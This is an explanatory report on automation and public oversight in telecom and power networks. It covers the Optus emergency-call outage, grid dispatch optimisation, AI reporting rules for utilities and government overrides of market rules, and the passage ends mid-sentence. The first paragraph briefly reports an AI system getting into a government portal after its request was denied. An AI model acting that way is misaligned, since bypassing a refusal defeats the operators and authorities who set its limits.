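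Pearce (2026) described the industry's worry in a November trade press article, *Autonomous networks are one thing*. He asks how far operators can safely let an agent act alone when they have no proof of what it did, why it did it, or whether it stayed within the limits they had set. He points to recent incidents, including one in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after its first request was denied.

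It is easier to prove what an agent did than why it did it. Network equipment can keep its own record of every changed setting, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account. The function that tunes the margin between two masts gives the same answer whenever an engineer feeds in the same counts of dropped calls, but an agent given the same data twice may choose differently. The agent's explanation also comes from the same kind of model as its choice. Deutsche Telekom promises "structured, explainable reasoning" from MINDR, which should help an engineer follow a decision, but a plausible explanation does not prove that the agent acted for that reason.

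### The Optus failure of September 2025

A failed network change has done more than any other failure to put Australia's telephone companies under public scrutiny. People planned, reviewed and carried out the change, and no AI agent was involved.

In the early hours of 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia were upgrading firewalls, devices that filter network traffic, for Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company. They had upgraded fifteen of eighteen without trouble. An engineer then took the sixteenth out of service to upgrade it, but nobody had diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls, but not calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number.

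The failure lasted about 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Of the 605 emergency calls it may have affected, 455 appear not to have connected, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. Early reports linked the failure to four deaths. Optus later put the number at two, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026.

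An independent review that Optus's board commissioned from executive Kerry Schott identified ten mistakes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's blog post, goes through them. Nokia had picked a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include diverting the traffic, and three Nokia engineers reviewed it without noticing the gap. The paperwork classed the change as having "no impact", and the asset database listed the firewall as "low risk". In earlier upgrades of this type, engineers had not taken the equipment out of service. This time the engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution.

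Requiring human approval for critical changes would not have helped here, because the change was not labelled critical and three people had already approved the procedure.

A second safeguard failed. A phone that cannot make an emergency call on its own network is supposed to switch to another company's, which engineers call "camping on", but many phones did not. Optus's network kept trying to connect an emergency call for only 10 seconds, while other Australian networks allowed between 150 and 600. Optus had also used 600 seconds until the regulator raised concerns about a Google phone that could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Schott found no other significant difference between Optus's network and the others, though TelSoc, a society for telecommunications professionals, said it was still unresolved why so many phones failed to switch. Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds.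 If the shorter limit did contribute, public influence over an automatic system, through the regulator, worked as intended on the earlier problem but made a different failure worse.

### Why nobody noticed for 13 hours

Alarms went off at both Nokia and Optus during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had caused a false alarm. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether it was connected to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the work afterwards missed the rising rate of failed calls. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so normal calls from the rest of the country hid the regional failure. Five customers told an Optus call centre they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre did not pass on the warnings, according to AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage*.

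The Optus fault was probably harder to notice because ordinary calls still worked. If they had failed too, millions of customers would have noticed within minutes. When AT&T's switches began resetting in 1990, engineers saw the problem almost at once but struggled to stop it. The Optus fault was simple to fix, but for about 13 hours nobody understood that anything was wrong.

Schott attributed the mistakes to carelessness and poor discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed, and that the review barely examines why those choices seemed sensible at the time. The post goes too far in denying that anyone departed from a process, since some engineers had skipped the meetings meant to assess the work. But its main objection is a good one, because carelessness does not explain why three reviewers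 missed the same step. Elisa tests each change on a digital model of the network to estimate its effect on customers before it goes live, which looks more promising than telling people to be more careful.

### What the Australian authorities did

Optus already had a legal duty to carry emergency calls and to check on the welfare of callers who couldn't get through during a major outage. It had broken the same rules during a nationwide outage in November 2023, for which Optus companies paid more than A$12 million in penalties. The Department of Infrastructure's *Review into the Optus outage of 8 November 2023* records that the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of that outage. One was to create a "custodian" to oversee the whole emergency-call service. Officials also tightened the emergency-call rules in April 2025, but the changes took effect only on 1 November, six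 weeks after the second failure, according to the opposition senator Sarah Henderson's *Senate inquiry to uncover the truth on catastrophic Optus triple zero outage*.

The second failure sped up reforms. The Triple Zero Custodian (2026) reports that it now has a function in law and that the communications department set up a division for it in October 2025. It also reports that in December the communications minister ordered new rules that would require companies to keep public registers of their outages by 30 June 2026.

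In July 2026 the industry's regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of two legal duties, with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 per breach. The theoretical maximum total is about A$251 million, roughly twenty times what Optus companies paid over the 2023 outage.

In September 2026 a Senate committee went further, recommending that the government consider a public body to answer emergency calls, a job that Telstra, the largest telephone company, and its predecessor have done since 1961. It also called for reliability standards backed by penalties, and for roaming, so that customers could use a rival's network when their own was down. Labor senators opposed the roaming proposal, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry. According to Information Age's *Triple Zero should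 be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026), the committee also criticised the regulator, citing slow reporting and weak powers to gather information.

So the public still had authority over the network. Parliament could question executives, ministers could order new rules, and a regulator could sue. But none of them could see the failure while it was happening, because they depended on a company that had not seen it either. The pressure has not stopped further failures. On 8 July 2026 a nationwide Telstra outage disrupted 604 emergency calls. Telstra told senators that it had been warned about a software timing fault and had not completed the relevant update, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from The Nationals, a political party.

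The government is also reviewing Triple Zero law as a whole, as the review of the 2023 outage recommended in early 2024. The results are due in March 2027, according to Sarah Henderson's *Labor’s triple zero review a staggering admission of failure*. In RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*, Deutsche Telekom's head of technology innovation says he expects to add network AI capabilities every six to nine months. At that pace, an operator could add new capabilities four to six times in the roughly three years between the recommendation and the results.

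## Power grids: the optimisation that schedules power stations

A telephone network that runs out of circuits can turn callers away, but power stations have to generate electricity at the moment people use it. For much of the twentieth century, utility employees called dispatchers decided which stations would supply it. An optimisation program now makes that choice roughly every five minutes for about two-thirds of American electricity demand, and another program plans the following day.

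### Balancing from second to second

The wires of a grid store practically no energy. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the motion of the spinning generators, which slow down together. The frequency of the supply, normally 60 hertz (cycles a second) in North America and 50 in Europe, falls with them. Just after a sudden loss of supply, it falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / 2H hertz per second.

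Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost supply as a share of the capacity that was running. H is how many seconds the generators could sustain full output using only the energy in their motion. If a 60-hertz grid with H = 4 loses 2 per cent of its supply, the frequency drops by 60 × 0.02 / 8, or 0.15 hertz, each second. In Texas, automatic relays start disconnecting customers at 59.3 hertz, which the frequency would reach in less than five seconds at that rate.

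No dispatcher could telephone a power station in that time. Instead, a governor on each large generator opens a valve as the machine slows, letting in more steam, gas or water. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency slightly low. Automatic generation control, which utilities began to install around 1930, corrects the rest. Every few seconds it works out a region's imbalance:

imbalance = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β(f − 60),

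where f is the current frequency and β is the number of megawatts the region should contribute for each hertz of error. Suppose a region is sending its neighbours 50 MW less than planned, the frequency is 59.98 hertz and β is 1,000. The imbalance is −50 − 20 = −70, so the computer signals selected stations to produce 70 MW more.

Governors and automatic generation control follow fixed rules, and nobody approves their individual actions. They keep the grid in balance, but they need stations that are already running and have spare capacity. People kept control of unit commitment and dispatch for longer. Unit commitment is the choice of which stations to start and stop over the coming hours or day, and dispatch sets how much each running station produces.

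### Dispatchers, slide rules and the first computers

By the 1920s, dispatchers at large utilities worked with a network diagram, a telephone and tables of each station's running costs. They commonly loaded the most efficient station fully before turning to the next. In the early 1930s, engineers settled on the better rule of comparing the cost of the next megawatt-hour at each station.

Suppose the next megawatt-hour costs 10 + 0.1a dollars at a station producing a megawatts, and 16 + 0.05b dollars at another producing b. To supply 240 MW as cheaply as possible, the dispatcher sets both stations to 120 MW, where the next megawatt-hour costs $22 at each. If the two costs differed, moving a little output from the more expensive station to the cheaper one would save money. Some utilities gave their dispatchers slide rules marked with each station's costs. The dispatcher lined up the scales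 at a single cost and read off each station's output.

This method ignored the energy lost as heat in long lines, which raises the cost of power from distant stations. In the 1950s, partly to account for these losses, utilities bought analogue computers, which represented costs and outputs as voltages. Some connected the computers directly to the automatic generation control, so the dispatcher no longer had to relay each change. Digital computers replaced them in the 1960s and 1970s and could also plan when to start stations.

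Unlike telephone operators, dispatchers still have jobs. They watch for trouble, arrange repairs with the owners of lines and stations, and handle emergencies, but they no longer work out the schedule.

A traditional utility scheduled its own stations using its own cost estimates. The next large change began in the late 1990s, when independent system operators took over scheduling in many regions under federal rules meant to open the industry to competition. They run the grid but own no power stations, and they schedule stations using the owners' offers to sell instead of a utility's cost estimates. Among these operators, PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, MISO covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, and ERCOT covers most of Texas.

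### The problem the computer solves

For station i in hour t, let p be its output in megawatts. Let u be 1 if the station is running and 0 if it is off, and let v be 1 if it starts up in that hour. Unit commitment means choosing all of these to minimise

Σₜ Σᵢ (cᵢpᵢₜ + nᵢuᵢₜ + sᵢvᵢₜ),

where c is the station's offer per megawatt-hour, n is the hourly cost of keeping it running and s is the cost of a start. The main constraints are:

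- Σᵢ pᵢₜ = Dₜ, so total output equals the forecast demand D in every hour;
- mᵢuᵢₜ ≤ pᵢₜ ≤ Mᵢuᵢₜ, so a running station stays between its minimum and maximum output, and a station that is off produces nothing;
- vᵢₜ ≥ uᵢₜ − uᵢ,ₜ₋₁, so a station that was off an hour ago and is running now incurs the cost of a start;
- −Fₗ ≤ fₗₜ ≤ Fₗ, so the flow f on each line l stays within the line's limit F.

Real versions also limit how fast a station can change its output and how soon it can stop after starting. They keep some capacity in reserve and require the flows to stay within limits even if any one important line or station fails.

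Dispatch is the same problem for the next few minutes, with the running stations already chosen. A computer only has to find their outputs, which takes seconds. Unit commitment is much harder because it also involves choosing whether each station is on or off in each hour. A thousand stations over 24 hours require 24,000 on–off choices, which can be combined in 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways.

The solver can rule out many schedules at once. It first allows stations to be partly on, say 0.4 of a station, which makes the problem easy and gives a cost that no real schedule can beat. Then it picks a station with a fractional value, solves the problem again with that station fully on and with it fully off, and repeats the process on each of these branches. It drops any branch whose lowest possible cost is above the cost of a complete schedule it has found. If the best schedule so far costs $10 million and no remaining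 branch could cost less than $9.99 million, that schedule is within 0.1 per cent of the best possible, and the solver can stop.

MISO's day-ahead problem includes more than a thousand generating units. Its engineers have described giving the solver about 20 minutes and aiming for a gap of about 0.1 per cent. The whole process, from the deadline for offers to the published schedule, takes about three hours.

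Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren showed in 2008 that schedules with almost the same total cost can give individual stations quite different profits. Which stations run, and how much their owners earn, may then depend on when the solver happens to stop.

### A city with two power stations

A city needs 250 MW. Station A is far away, can produce more than the city needs and costs $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it carries at most 150 MW. Station B is in the city, costs $50 and can produce up to 300 MW. Writing a and b for the two outputs, the problem for one hour is to minimise

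20a + 50b, subject to a + b = 250, 0 ≤ a ≤ 150 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 300.

Each megawatt produced at A instead of B saves $30 an hour, so A should produce as much as the line can carry. The schedule is therefore 150 MW from A and 100 MW from B, at a cost of 150 × 20 + 100 × 50 = $8,000 an hour. With a bigger line, A could supply the whole city for $5,000 an hour.

PJM, MISO and ERCOT calculate a separate price for each place, equal to the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. The line to the city is full, so an extra unit there has to come from B, and the price is $50. Next to station A, the extra unit can come from A, so the price is $20. City customers pay 250 × $50 = $12,500, of which A receives $3,000 and B receives $5,000. The remaining $4,500 is the price difference multiplied by the flow on the line. American system operators pass most of such revenue to companies that hold financial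 rights to it.

On–off choices make pricing harder. Suppose B cannot run below 120 MW. The city still needs B, so A has to drop to 130 MW and the hour now costs $8,600. The line then has spare capacity, so A would supply the next megawatt-hour and the city's price falls to $20. Station B earns $2,400 for power that cost $6,000 to make. Operators cover such losses with a separate payment, called uplift, which customers fund.

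### Adding a charge for carbon

Suppose a legislature now charges both stations for their carbon dioxide. Station A emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour and B emits 0.4 tonnes. With a charge of x dollars a tonne, and without the minimum output for B, A costs 20 + x and B costs 50 + 0.4x. The two are equal when

20 + x = 50 + 0.4x, which gives x = 50.

At that point both stations cost $70 per megawatt-hour. Below $50 a tonne, A is still cheaper, so the schedule stays at 150 MW from A and 100 MW from B. Above $50, B is cheaper and can supply the whole city, so the schedule changes to 250 MW from B and none from A. At $60, for example, A costs $80 and B costs $74. The line then carries no power, so the price is $74 at both ends.

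| Charge per tonne | Station A | Station B | Emissions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 150 MW | 100 MW | 190 tonnes |
| $30 | 150 MW | 100 MW | 190 tonnes |
| $60 | 0 MW | 250 MW | 100 tonnes |

A charge set by law has reversed the order of the stations, and legislators didn't need to read the solver's code to do it. They did need to understand something about the grid, because in this example a charge of $30 raises the cost of electricity without changing emissions. A real grid has hundreds of stations with different costs, so a rising charge would usually change the schedule in many small steps instead of one large one.

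The legislature could also leave prices unchanged and limit emissions directly by adding the constraint a + 0.4b ≤ 145. Together with a + b = 250, this gives 75 MW from A and 175 MW from B, for $10,250 an hour. This schedule costs $2,250 an hour more than the original and avoids 45 tonnes of emissions an hour, at $50 per tonne.

Delaware and Maryland, both in PJM's region, belong to a group of states that makes large fossil-fuel power stations buy an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The stations' owners can include this cost in their offers, and PJM's optimiser then treats it like any other cost. A coal station in neighbouring West Virginia needs no allowances, so some production may move across the state line. The states can change the schedule only by changing the costs of stations under their authority.

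### Who sets the objective and constraints

A system operator's tariff is a public legal document that sets out how the operator schedules stations and calculates prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve the tariffs of PJM and MISO. The president nominates FERC's commissioners and the Senate confirms them. ERCOT's grid lies within Texas, so the state's Public Utility Commission oversees its market instead.

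| Part of the two-station problem | Who supplies it | Who can change the rules for it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of lowest total cost | The operator, in its tariff | FERC, or the Texas commission for ERCOT |
| Offers of $20 and $50 | Station owners | The same regulators, through offer limits |
| Line limit of 150 MW | The line's owner | FERC and the bodies that write reliability standards |
| Demand of 250 MW | The operator's forecast | The operator, within its tariff |
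| Carbon charge | A legislature or an agency it empowers | The legislature |

The city needs at least 100 MW from Station B whatever the price, so B's owner could offer its power at $500 instead of $50. PJM's software tests for this kind of market power and can replace such an offer with one based on the station's costs. Outside firms called market monitors also look for abuse and report on flaws in the rules. Monitoring Analytics does this for PJM, and Potomac Economics does it for MISO and ERCOT.

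FERC has changed the calculation itself. In 2019 it found PJM's method of pricing power from fast-starting stations unjust and unreasonable, and PJM started using a new method in 2021. That year FERC also ordered the owners of transmission lines to adjust their limits for air temperature, because a line can safely carry more on a cold day. In the example, raising the line's limit from 150 to 170 MW would save 20 × 30 = $600 an hour.

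A grid operator can change its solver without changing the aim of the schedule. PJM did this in 2004, when it replaced an older approximate method with the branching search for its day-ahead schedule, and it estimated the saving at about $60 million a year. Governments have sometimes overruled the resulting prices by order, but ordinary tariff changes have probably shaped the schedule more.

### When people step in

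How often operators intervene depends on whether approving a dispatch counts as intervening. PJM's dispatch software produces several solutions, each based on a different adjustment to the demand forecast, and a dispatcher approves one. If approval counts, a person intervenes in every dispatch. Baum and Laux's term for this role is a gate. ERCOT's software sends out new targets at least every five minutes without waiting for approval, and staff intervene when they see a problem, which makes them a switch in Baum and Laux's terms.

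Staff also change the optimiser's schedule by changing its inputs. An operator who thinks evening supply will be tighter than forecast can raise the demand figure. In the two-station city, adding 20 MW makes B produce 120 MW instead of 100 and costs another $1,000 an hour. California's market monitor has reported adjustments of more than 1,000 MW in evening hours, and they were a regular practice there.

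Operators can also order a particular station to run, for instance to hold up the voltage in one area. If the market price doesn't cover that station's costs, the operator pays uplift. In recent years uplift has cost PJM's customers less than 1 per cent of their total wholesale power bill. That share is only a rough guide to how much operators intervene, because uplift also covers losses from ordinary scheduling, like station B's, and some manual changes require no payment.

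All of this depends on an accurate picture of the grid, and failed control-room software has contributed to blackouts by leaving operators without one.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can look up PJM's prices at thousands of locations, updated every five minutes. PJM publishes station owners' offers about four months later, without naming the stations, and ERCOT publishes them with names after 60 days. The detailed network model is confidential because it would help someone plan an attack, and the companies that make the solvers keep their code secret. An outsider can therefore read the rules and study the results but usually can't rerun yesterday's schedule, although a market monitor can come much closer to doing so.

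Checking an answer doesn't require knowing how the solver found it. In the two-station city, b = 250 − a, so any valid schedule costs

20a + 50(250 − a) = 12,500 − 30a.

Since a can't exceed 150, the cost can't be below 12,500 − 4,500 = $8,000. That one line proves the schedule is the cheapest possible, however it was produced. The 30 is the difference between the two prices. In general, the prices from a dispatch calculation supply this kind of proof. With thousands of on-off choices, the proof becomes far too long to read, but a separate program can still check that a schedule respects every limit and add up its cost.

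A trained model that proposed a schedule directly would come with no such proof. Somebody would have to run an optimiser alongside it to find out how good the schedule was.

### Trained models and agents in 2026

Utilities mostly use trained models for tasks around the optimiser. The models forecast weather and demand and find trees growing too close to power lines, according to Utility Dive (2026). The demand forecast matters most for the schedule because it becomes D in the optimisation. If a model predicted 150 MW for the two-station city instead of 250 MW, the day-ahead plan would leave B switched off. If B took several hours to start, 100 MW of demand would have no supply.

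In September 2026 Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, said it would use Google's WeatherNext 2 model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief, Tami Wilson, told reporters that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW. If the utility has scheduled too little power, emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. For a 100 MW shortfall, that is $1,000 per megawatt-hour, twenty times what station B charges. Google is also helping the utility build its own forecasting model, which will account for two artificial lakes large enough to affect the local weather.

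A forecast doesn't start or stop anything itself, but when software feeds it straight into the optimiser, it changes the schedule without anyone deciding to follow it. Wilson said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management. The utility also plans to use AI agents for processes with several steps, but declined to say which ones.

Much of the new public money is for tools that help people plan or decide. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI, launched its first funded projects at a summit on 22 July 2026 (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*). The grid tools it funds are meant to help manage operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Connection studies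 check whether the grid can take a new power station or a large new customer. Grid operators find faults in 80 to 90 per cent of developers' applications to connect, according to POWER Magazine, and the department is developing AI agents to help developers correct these faults before applying.

ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is also about connections. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes it as machine learning for planning connections, which is separate from dispatch. A poor connection study can delay a project by years or leave a line overloaded later, but engineers have time to find the mistake.

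Other Genesis Mission projects deal more directly with operating the grid. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from NLR (the national laboratory formerly called NREL), describes large reusable models that could support forecasting, grid control and assessment of the grid's condition. NLR's *Genesis Mission* also lists a University of Alaska Fairbanks project, funded by the programme, on real-time AI for the state's utilities.

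GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, is an assistant for control-room staff. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, a language model passes the calculation to conventional solvers, and the assistant explains the answer and recommends what to do. The laboratory reports consistently correct results with several language models, and says GridMind does not replace operators. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) points out that GridMind's trials used standard test networks rather than measurements from a working grid. The paper describes tests of a similar assistant on a model of the Greek grid, where it had to wait for an operator's approval before acting.

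OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, based on a 2026 panel that included California's grid operator, describes three AI systems that are moving from pilot to production. OATI sells grid software, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. An AI system in production may also only search manuals or draft reports. To judge how much it decides, one would need to know whether it can send instructions to a power station and whether a person must approve them first.

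Utilities have been cautious partly because they can't always check what an AI system did. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system had read, what it did and why. Sean Burri, an engineer at the utility Dominion Energy, writes in Utility Dive that engineers may also disregard a model if they can't see why it predicts, for example, a 45-minute repair instead of 60 minutes. Neither problem arises in the same form with dispatch, where the inputs and limits are explicit.

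Software is starting to adjust electricity demand directly. When a utility asks a data centre to use less power, a program made by the company Emerald AI slows, pauses or moves the centre's computing work. In a British test, it cut the power use of a group of AI computers by more than a third in under a minute. If the two-station city had a 90 MW data centre that could do the same, it would need 30 MW less from station B and save $1,500 an hour.

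The utility and the data centre agree beforehand on the maximum size, length and frequency of power cuts, and the data centre sets a minimum power level to protect critical work. But they disagree about the override. Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California, insists on full control of the switch that disconnects a data centre, and its chief operating officer calls this "non-negotiable". An executive at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, says data centres find this hard to accept because they lose control and a sudden cut could damage their equipment.

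### New York's reporting order

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered them to report on their use of AI. The commission already knew that utilities were using models to predict outages and electricity use, and that National Grid was using a system called GridCARE to look for spare capacity for large customers. But it said the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". It listed risks to the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure: invented output, bias, poor transparency, privacy problems, wrong settings, cyberattacks and brittleness.

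According to Utility Dive, each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses, along with its policies, procedures and protocols for them. The commission will then assess those procedures against widely accepted frameworks for governing AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must also report twice a year and state what type of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

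The first filings were due within 60 days, by about 16 November. National Grid said it would provide its inventory. The press does not seem to have covered the filings by early December, so it is hard to tell how much detail the companies gave.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this covers an optimiser that schedules power stations, which the European Commission's guidelines might well exclude. But the order probably doesn't cover the state's main optimiser, because the order applies to utilities under the state commission, while the New York Independent System Operator runs dispatch under a tariff that FERC approves. The uses King (2026) lists in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* are inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

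Arizona had opened an inquiry six months earlier. Its title refers to using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably" (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026), so its initial focus was more on the benefits.

In October Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a review like New York's. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* reports their claim that recent California wildfires were ten times larger than a utility's AI forecast predicted. One bad forecast doesn't show that AI forecasts are worse in general, and the officials don't compare it with an older model's forecast for the same fires. They also cite reports that conventional models predicted the extent of a February storm in the northeast more accurately than AI models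 did, which is a fairer comparison but covers only one storm.

Their petition asks utilities to state the objectives of each AI system and how closely people oversee it. It explicitly covers grid and power plant operation, and systems from outside suppliers.

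## When governments overruled power market rules

Regulators usually change a power market's software slowly, by amending the rules it follows. Since 2021, public authorities in Texas, the European Union and the PJM region have also acted faster, because an automatic rule had produced, or was about to produce, a result they would not accept. Texas raised a price, European ministers stopped a price limit from rising, and the governor of Pennsylvania negotiated a limit on payments to power stations. The rules were fixed formulas and optimisers, not trained models.

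### Texas, February 2021

ERCOT pays power stations only for the electricity they produce. To reward stations for being ready in rare emergencies, Texas uses a fixed formula that raises the price as spare capacity runs out. In February 2021 the formula could raise the price to $9,000 per megawatt-hour. This was both the legal cap on offers and the figure the state used for the value of lost load, meaning what a customer would pay to avoid losing power.

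Early on Monday 15 February, during Winter Storm Uri, ERCOT began ordering local companies to disconnect customers. Almost half of Texas's generating equipment froze. The frequency stayed at or below 59.4 hertz for just over four minutes, and the grid could have lasted only nine minutes at that level, according to the Supreme Court of Texas in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). The disconnections eventually exceeded 10,000 MW. Yet at times that day electricity cost only about $1,200 per megawatt-hour.

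The formula used spare capacity, and disconnected customers no longer counted as demand. Suppose customers want 60,000 MW, the working stations can produce 50,000, and ERCOT disconnects 12,000 to keep a small reserve. The remaining customers use 48,000 MW, so the software calculates 2,000 MW of spare capacity even though a fifth of demand is unmet. ERCOT needed a reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed the formula was treating that reserve as a sign that the disconnections had ended.

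The Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose three members the governor appoints, held an emergency meeting that evening. State law gives it "complete authority" over ERCOT, and it ordered ERCOT to count the disconnected demand when setting prices. ERCOT's staff left the formula unchanged and entered the disconnected megawatts in an existing field meant for demand that had temporarily moved to a neighbouring grid, according to ERCOT's notice to the market. The change took effect at 10.15 that night, according to ERCOT (2021), less than a day after the disconnections began.

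The same order suspended a consumer protection that looked likely to backfire. Once power stations had earned a certain amount in a year, the price ceiling was supposed to fall to $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was higher. The commission feared that gas would rise above $180 per million British thermal units, which would put this "low" ceiling above $9,000.

The commissioners also told ERCOT to raise the prices it had already charged that day, then changed their minds on 16 February. S&P Global (2021) quotes one of them, Arthur D'Andrea, arguing against repricing if it would hurt people "through no fault of their own". The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Directing ERCOT* (2021) records that a second commissioner abstained on this point.

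The worst dispute was over when the $9,000 price should have ended. ERCOT stopped disconnecting customers just before midnight on 17 February, but stayed in its highest state of emergency and kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. The commission's order had referred only to demand that "is being shed". The state's independent market monitor supported the order, but wanted ERCOT to correct prices for the last 33 hours because the shortage was over by then. Mondaq's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two Step* puts the excessive charges at $16 billion and reports that the commission did not order ERCOT to correct them. The net amount that changed hands was smaller because many companies both bought and sold power.

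All three commissioners resigned and some utilities went bankrupt. Luminant, a power company that said it had lost a net $1 billion buying electricity at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, challenged the two orders in court. An appeals court struck them down in 2023, reasoning that state law leaves prices to competition. Haynes Boone's *ERCOT Winter Storm Uri Repricing Decision from Third Court of Appeals* explains that the ruling could have forced ERCOT to recalculate most of the storm's prices.

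The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in June 2024. It noted that the law requires competition only "to the greatest extent feasible" and also makes the commission responsible for a reliable grid. The judges declined to consider whether the higher price or the disconnections had saved the grid, because they thought the commission was better qualified to manage an electricity system.

It is unclear how much the higher price helped. A frozen power station can't generate at any price. But a gas-fired plant that burns 8 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour would spend $1,440 on fuel with gas at $180 per million, so it would lose money selling at $1,200. A high price also gives factories a reason to shut down and leave more power for others. These last two points support the order while customers were without power, but they are much weaker for the 33 hours afterwards.

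In 2021 ERCOT held the price at $9,000 for about 83 hours. Texas has since lowered the main ceiling to $5,000. In its *Order Amending §25.505* (2021), the commission also stopped tying the low ceiling to the price of gas. A later Emergency Pricing Program cuts the ceiling to $2,000 after prices have been at the maximum for 12 hours within a 24-hour period. The program stems from a 2021 state law, according to the Freestone County Times' *Emergency Pricing Program (EPP) to Set New Limit on Wholesale Electricity Prices*.

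### Europe, 2022

One optimiser, EUPHEMIA, sets the next day's electricity prices for most of the continent. By noon, buyers and sellers submit orders to power exchanges, and grid operators supply the limits on flows between price zones, many of which are whole countries. EUPHEMIA then chooses which orders to accept so as to maximise

(value of the accepted purchases to buyers) − (cost of the accepted sales to sellers),

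subject to supply matching demand in every zone and flows staying within their limits. Some orders are all-or-nothing, for instance from a power station that will run for eight hours or stay off. EUPHEMIA therefore has to search through on–off choices, as in unit commitment. It sets one price per zone instead of one for each location.

The calculation needs a maximum price. Suppose buyers in one zone want 1,000 MW at any price, but local stations and import lines at full capacity can supply only 950 MW. No price balances supply and demand, so EUPHEMIA sets the price at the maximum and some buyers get less than they ordered. Italy's energy regulator gave this as the basic reason for the limit, according to *Decision No 01/2023* (2023) by ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between national energy regulators.

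EU law prohibits a maximum wholesale electricity price, but it allows a technical limit if that limit is high enough not to restrict trade unnecessarily. It also requires the exchanges to raise the limit automatically when they expect prices to reach it. Under the rule in force in 2022, if the price in a single zone exceeded 60 per cent of the limit for a single hour, the limit for the whole market rose by €1,000 per megawatt-hour.

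After a French price spike in April, which ACER describes as the first trigger that year, the price limit rose from €3,000 to €4,000 in May. On 17 August the price in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reached the new limit. On 23 August SDAC (2022), the joint project of exchanges and grid operators that runs the calculation, announced that the limit would rise to €5,000 from 20 September.

By then Europe was in an energy crisis, and raising the limit on electricity prices was politically difficult. At an extraordinary meeting on 9 September, energy ministers called for the immediate suspension of the automatic increase. Nord Pool's *No changes in harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC from 20 September* (2022) quotes them as wanting to send "a signal of confidence". Four days after the meeting, with confirmation from ACER and the European Commission, SDAC cancelled the increase.

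The ministers had acted quickly, but their call had a weak legal basis. It appeared in a summary of the meeting, and the approved rule was still in force. Luxembourg's regulator later told ACER that under that rule the limit should have risen to €5,000, and that a rule still applies while it is being amended.

The exchanges proposed a much stricter trigger on 15 September. Prices would have to exceed 70 per cent of the limit for five hours, spread over three days. ACER thought this went too far, because prices could keep hitting the limit without ever causing it to rise, and the limit would then restrict trade and discourage investment. But it also worried about raising the limit several times in quick succession. Power companies can't build stations in a few weeks, so consumers would pay producers more and get little or no extra electricity.

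Under ACER's compromise, adopted in January 2023, the limit rises by €500 if prices exceed 70 per cent of it on at least two days within any 30. The increase takes effect after 28 days, and new spikes during that time don't trigger another. National regulators also wanted a way to lower the limit after a calm period. ACER refused because an EU regulation keeps a higher limit in place until the next increase. Legislators would have to change that regulation before the limit could come down.

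Cancelling the increase to €5,000 probably had little direct effect on bills, since prices came nowhere near €4,000 the following winter. It may have helped some traders, because the deposits they must provide can depend on the price limit. High average prices came mostly from expensive gas, which neither limit addressed. EU governments responded to those prices in October 2022 by agreeing to a temporary cap of €180 per megawatt-hour on the revenue of wind farms, nuclear stations and other producers with low running costs. The cap let governments take some of the producers' extra income without changing the prices that EUPHEMIA calculated.

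### How PJM's capacity auction sets a price

PJM pays power stations for electricity, as ERCOT does, but it also pays them to promise to be available in a future year. An auction sets the price of this promise, which PJM calls capacity.

PJM first uses a reliability model to estimate how much reserve it needs to keep shortages down to one event in ten years. It also rates each type of power station by how much it is likely to produce when the grid is most at risk. The amount of capacity PJM needs is then

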